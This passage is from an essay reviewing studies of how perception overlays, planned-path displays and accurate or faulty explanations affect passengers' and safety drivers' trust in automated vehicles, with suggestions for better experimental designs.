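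No display significantly changed the overall awareness score or how clear the car's next action seemed. Showing the planned path made the reasons for the car's behaviour seem clearer when the display also coloured the objects, and less clear when it didn't, probably because a path on its own doesn't show what the car is responding to.

The steering rating fell even though everyone watched the same drive. Colley and colleagues suggest a halo effect, in which a poor impression of one ability affects judgements of others. They also conclude that people who saw no display trusted the car too much, and that displays like these could correct this. That is possible, but the study did not measure how well the car could drive, so it cannot show that the lower ratings were more accurate. The mistakes on the screen came from networks that the researchers later ran on phone footage and that did not influence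 the driving.

### A planned path over a human's driving

The next project studied how to display predicted paths and their uncertainty. In *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles on Trust*, Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023) first showed 280 people a simulated drive with no paths or with one of 12 path designs, which varied in shape, colour and transparency. None of the designs differed significantly from showing no paths in trust, perceived safety or workload. In the abstract, the researchers call colour the best way to convey uncertainty, but they found that no design was clearly best and chose a coloured line partly because of earlier work.

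They then showed 238 other people a film of nearly seven minutes from a prototype car. The film marked the car's own planned path, other vehicles' predicted paths, both or neither. Each marked path was a line that changed from blue (certain) to red (uncertain). Trust averaged 3.71 with the car's own path and 3.41 without it, the opposite of the 2022 result. The 2022 arrows were hand-drawn over a crowded city centre, while a working planner produced the 2023 path in calmer surroundings. Either difference could have contributed to the reversal, but the researchers did not test them separately. The abstract also reports better perceived safety, but that difference was not statistically significant in the results.

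The researchers had a human drive the prototype to free computing power for recording. They calculated the planned path afterwards, so the planned path never controlled the car. Participants nevertheless rated the "automated vehicle" on its braking and steering, and rated both more highly when they could see predictions for other vehicles. Some wrote that they were astonished by how well it drove.

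Colley and colleagues consider the gap between the planned path and the actual drive minor, and note that no participant mentioned it. They may be right, but if the planner and the human behaved that similarly, viewers could not tell which was in control, and they credited the software with the human's driving. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test calibration, which would require measuring the automation's ability and comparing different levels of it.

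In *Visualizing imperfect situation detection and prediction in automated vehicles*, Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2024) repeated part of the 2022 study, this time with 76 people, and found no significant effect on trust. In a second study, 22 people uploaded videos of scenes they thought would be difficult for an automated car, and software added the overlays. Their awareness scores rose, but their trust again did not change significantly.

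### Three days with an imperfect display

Because first impressions may fade, Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025) followed 50 people over three days in *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*. Each morning and evening, participants watched an eight-minute film of a commute in which road users and signs were coloured and symbols showed whether pedestrians would cross.

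Trust rose from 3.43 on the first day to 3.78 on the second and 3.92 on the third. Perceived safety, on a scale from −3 to 3, rose from 0.94 to 1.60 between the first and last days. Self-rated awareness and workload did not change significantly.

Every participant saw the displays, so the study cannot separate their effect from that of six uneventful rides. People might have grown just as comfortable without any overlay. The participants also saw the films in the same order, and the later ones may have been easier to follow.

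Of the 25 people who wrote comments, 10 complained about incorrect overlays. One saw a statue labelled as a person, and another noticed that the display had missed several people at a bus stop. Rapidly changing pedestrian symbols made some viewers anxious and gave one a headache. Participants ranked the vehicle colours first, and Jansen and colleagues suggest that people preferred the displays that seemed most reliable.

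The researchers take the results as a sign that repeated exposure can help people form realistic expectations. But they used the same networks on all three days, so trust in the software rose by half a point without the software improving. People either trusted it too little at first or too much by the end, and the study had no measure of performance that could show which.

Flicker annoyed viewers, but it was one of the few signs they had that the network's output was uncertain. A smoother display might be more popular but less informative. This is a concern for generated video such as Tesla's Reality View, which can fill in details missing from its input.

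### When the explanation is wrong

*What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2025) varied only the car's explanation of its driving. In the study, 232 people watched short films from the CARLA simulator, in which the car always drove correctly. A dashboard message, also read aloud, told viewers what the car was doing and why. Each person watched each of nine scenes three times.

For example, when the car braked for a pedestrian, the accurate version was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road". The second version had the right action but gave a cyclist as the reason. The third had the wrong reason and the wrong action, merging right.

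| Response | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0 to 10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Comfort relying on the car (0 to 10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in its driving (0 to 10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rather rely on the car than take control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

Viewers' confidence in the driving was 45 percent lower with the last version of the explanation than with the first, although the driving was identical. It was about another half a point lower when the action the explanation wrongly described would have caused a crash. Viewers saw every drive with all three explanations, so they probably paid more attention to the wording than they would on an ordinary trip, which may have made the effects larger.

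The lower ratings were less accurate as judgements of the driving in the films, but they might have been sensible guesses about how the car would drive in future. A message that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist is also a reason to doubt the planner if the planner uses the same object label, but the mistake may have nothing to do with the driving if a separate program writes the message. Participants could not tell which kind of car they were watching.

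Kaufman and colleagues counted an explanation as accurate if it matched what was happening on the road. By that standard, Model A's "slowing for pedestrian" is accurate and would probably earn high ratings. A company that relied on passengers' ratings to choose explanations could therefore pick plausible ones that are not faithful.

Jansen and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Woide and others, which found that information about the system supports trust only if people can compare it with the real world. Passengers can check only part of an explanation this way. They can see a pedestrian through the windscreen, but they cannot confirm that the pedestrian made the car brake.

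### Does more detail alarm people?

*A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) tested whether passengers would feel better if explanations were too vague to reveal mistakes. Thirty-nine people wore virtual-reality headsets for three rides of about four minutes each. On one ride, the spoken explanations used only broad terms such as "vehicle" and "road user". The other two rides had detailed explanations, of which 1 of 22 was wrong on one and 12 of 24 on the other. The mistakes never affected the driving.

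| Response | Vague | Detailed, 1 of 22 wrong | Detailed, 12 of 24 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (1 to 7) | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Feeling of safety (1 to 7) | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Wish to take over (1 to 7) | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses when confused, anxious or unsafe | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

People felt almost as anxious and as safe with vague explanations as with detailed ones that were nearly always right. The paper's abstract presents the vague explanations as making people feel less safe, but the difference from the mostly correct ones was only 0.04 points and was not significant. Frequent visible mistakes raised anxiety, but people's wish to take over was not significantly higher than with the mostly correct detailed explanations.

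Vague explanations keep people calm by hiding the difference between good and bad perception. If software confuses cyclists with pedestrians half the time, calling either one a "road user" is still correct every time. A passenger would hear the same words from a car that never confused them, so they could not adjust their trust to how well each car perceives.

It is harder to say whether the extra anxiety was justified. It was unnecessary on these rides, because the researchers had made the errors harmless. But similar errors could be dangerous on another ride, because cyclists and pedestrians move differently. In the Tempe crash, changing labels contributed to the software's failure to predict the pedestrian's path. Omeiza and colleagues asked people how they felt but not what they expected the car to do, so we cannot tell from their results whether people's judgements became more accurate.

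They also tracked participants' eyes and compared their gaze with that of one researcher who had taken the same rides. They found no significant link between a participant's anxiety and how much their gaze differed from the researcher's. It is unclear how the mistakes affected where people looked. Gaze differed most on the error-filled ride according to the paper's discussion, but the averages it reports show the largest difference on the ride with one mistake.

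### Testing predictions

Jansen and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Omeiza and others in which causal explanations made people better at tasks such as predicting the car's next action, but did not directly increase trust. In the online studies of CW-Net, people also predicted a car's behaviour better after seeing its concept labels.

Neither the Ulm studies nor the two studies of faulty explanations asked people to predict a driving model's failures from a heat map or an occupancy map. Yang, Liu and colleagues used heat maps to identify risky plans, but a statistical model made those predictions, so their result doesn't show that a person could make them from the same maps.

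An experiment on this would need recordings of a real planner, including some of its failures. Participants would see each scene up to the moment before the planner acted and predict what it would do. One group would see no map, another would see the planner's own map, and a third would see a map from a different scene. The third group matters because almost any display might make people look more carefully. Omeiza and colleagues cite earlier research in which placebo explanations had positive effects similar to those of real ones.

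Scoring viewers' predictions requires counting both the failures they catch and the successes they wrongly flag. Suppose the planner fails in 10 of 100 scenes. Someone who always predicts success is right 90 percent of the time but identifies no failures. Suppose also that people without a map flag 2 of the 10 failures and 9 of the 90 successes, while people with a map flag 6 failures and 45 successes. The map triples the number of failures they catch, but the gap between the share of failures and the share of successes they flag is 10 percentage points in both groups, so the map has mainly made them more suspicious. Displays that expose mistakes could easily have this effect.

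The crossing scene without the queued car would make a good test item. Many people who had seen Model A's attention view would wrongly predict a stop. They would be more likely to predict correctly if they had instead seen a map centred on the queued car.

Letting viewers ask questions might help them test their beliefs, but only if the answers are reliable. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness*, asked LLaVA, a general-purpose vision-language model, about five traffic scenes. It seemed to answer ordinary questions correctly but failed on misleading ones, such as why a car is turning left when it is turning right. So a safety driver whose question rests on a mistaken belief might not be corrected. LLaVA also had no part in the driving, so even its correct answers were only an observer's explanations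 of what the car did.

### Films, simulators and test tracks

Online films let researchers show hundreds of people the same drive and so detect small differences, such as the 0.3-point rise in trust that the 2023 Ulm study found. But viewers sit safely at home, cannot feel the car brake and cannot intervene. Colley and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of a monitor, a simulator and a real car, in which most but not all effects also appeared on the monitor.

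They also say that the online format limited them to subjective measures such as trust. An online study can't measure actions such as taking over from the car, but researchers can pause a film before the car acts and ask viewers what will happen next. They can then check the answers, as long as the software that produces the display is also driving the car.

In a simulator, researchers can stage dangerous failures safely and record when people brake, take over or look away. *A Transparency Paradox?* let participants press a button when they felt uneasy but did not let them take control, so that everyone would experience the same rides. The researchers also inserted the mistakes themselves, and a real network might fail in less obvious ways.

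Flohr and others ran a 2023 study, described by Jansen and colleagues, on real roads, which add motion and unpredictable traffic. They used a "Wizard of Oz" design, in which a person secretly plays the part of the automation. Coloured overlays made the car seem more understandable and useful. But because a person is in control, such a study cannot test whether a display helps people predict what software will do.

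On a test track, a safety driver can experience the software's real mistakes, and researchers can change the scene to check the driver's explanation, as they did in the CW-Net tests by removing the traffic cone. But track time is expensive, and too few drivers take part to measure how common a mistaken belief is. Researchers can use the track to discover such a belief, then use films to find out how many people share it and whether a display corrects it.

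### Passengers, safety drivers and engineers

Passengers usually cannot do much with a detailed explanation, and may prefer not to watch a screen. One participant in Omeiza and colleagues' study wanted to look at the buildings during the error-filled ride, but felt obliged to keep checking the car's decisions. According to Atakishiyev and colleagues, people tend to want explanations in risky situations rather than continuously, and before the car acts rather than afterwards.

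People may want an explanation, such as why the car swerved, but trust the car less once they have it. Jansen and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Ha and others in which trust in high-risk situations was highest when people were given no explanation.

A safety driver has to decide quickly whether to take over, and looking at a screen can delay that decision. Suppose a safety driver is supervising Model A as it approaches the crossing. After 2 seconds of braking, the car is 6 m from the crossing and travelling at 6 m/s. Stopping in time would take 3 m/s² of braking, which is firm but manageable. If the driver looks at the screen for the next second, the car will be 1 m from the crossing at 4 m/s. It would then need 8 m/s², close to the limit on a dry road, even if the driver reacted instantly. During that second, the screen would display "slowing for pedestrian", giving the driver a reason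 not to intervene.

Putting information on the windscreen may reduce this problem. In the first Ulm study, people rated their mental workload lower with the windscreen overlay than with the tablet, but the researchers did not measure how long anyone looked away from the road. An overlay can also clutter the view. Colley and colleagues describe an experiment by Kunze and others in which a light strip and a vibrating seat conveyed uncertainty, which let people pay more attention to the road.

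For safety drivers, how quickly and correctly they intervene matters more than how much they trust the car. Colley and colleagues cite a study by Helldin and others in which drivers who saw how certain the automation was took control sooner but trusted it less. If the study had used only a trust questionnaire, the display would have seemed unsuccessful.

Engineers can pause a recording, replay it and compare several displays, so they can cope with detail that would overwhelm a driver. Flickering labels and wrong reasons are useful to them because they may reveal a fault. The Ulm participants were mostly members of the public, so their ratings are weak evidence of how well engineers interpret the same pictures. A heat map can mislead engineers too if it highlights what they would have looked at themselves, but unlike passengers, they can check it with an intervention test.
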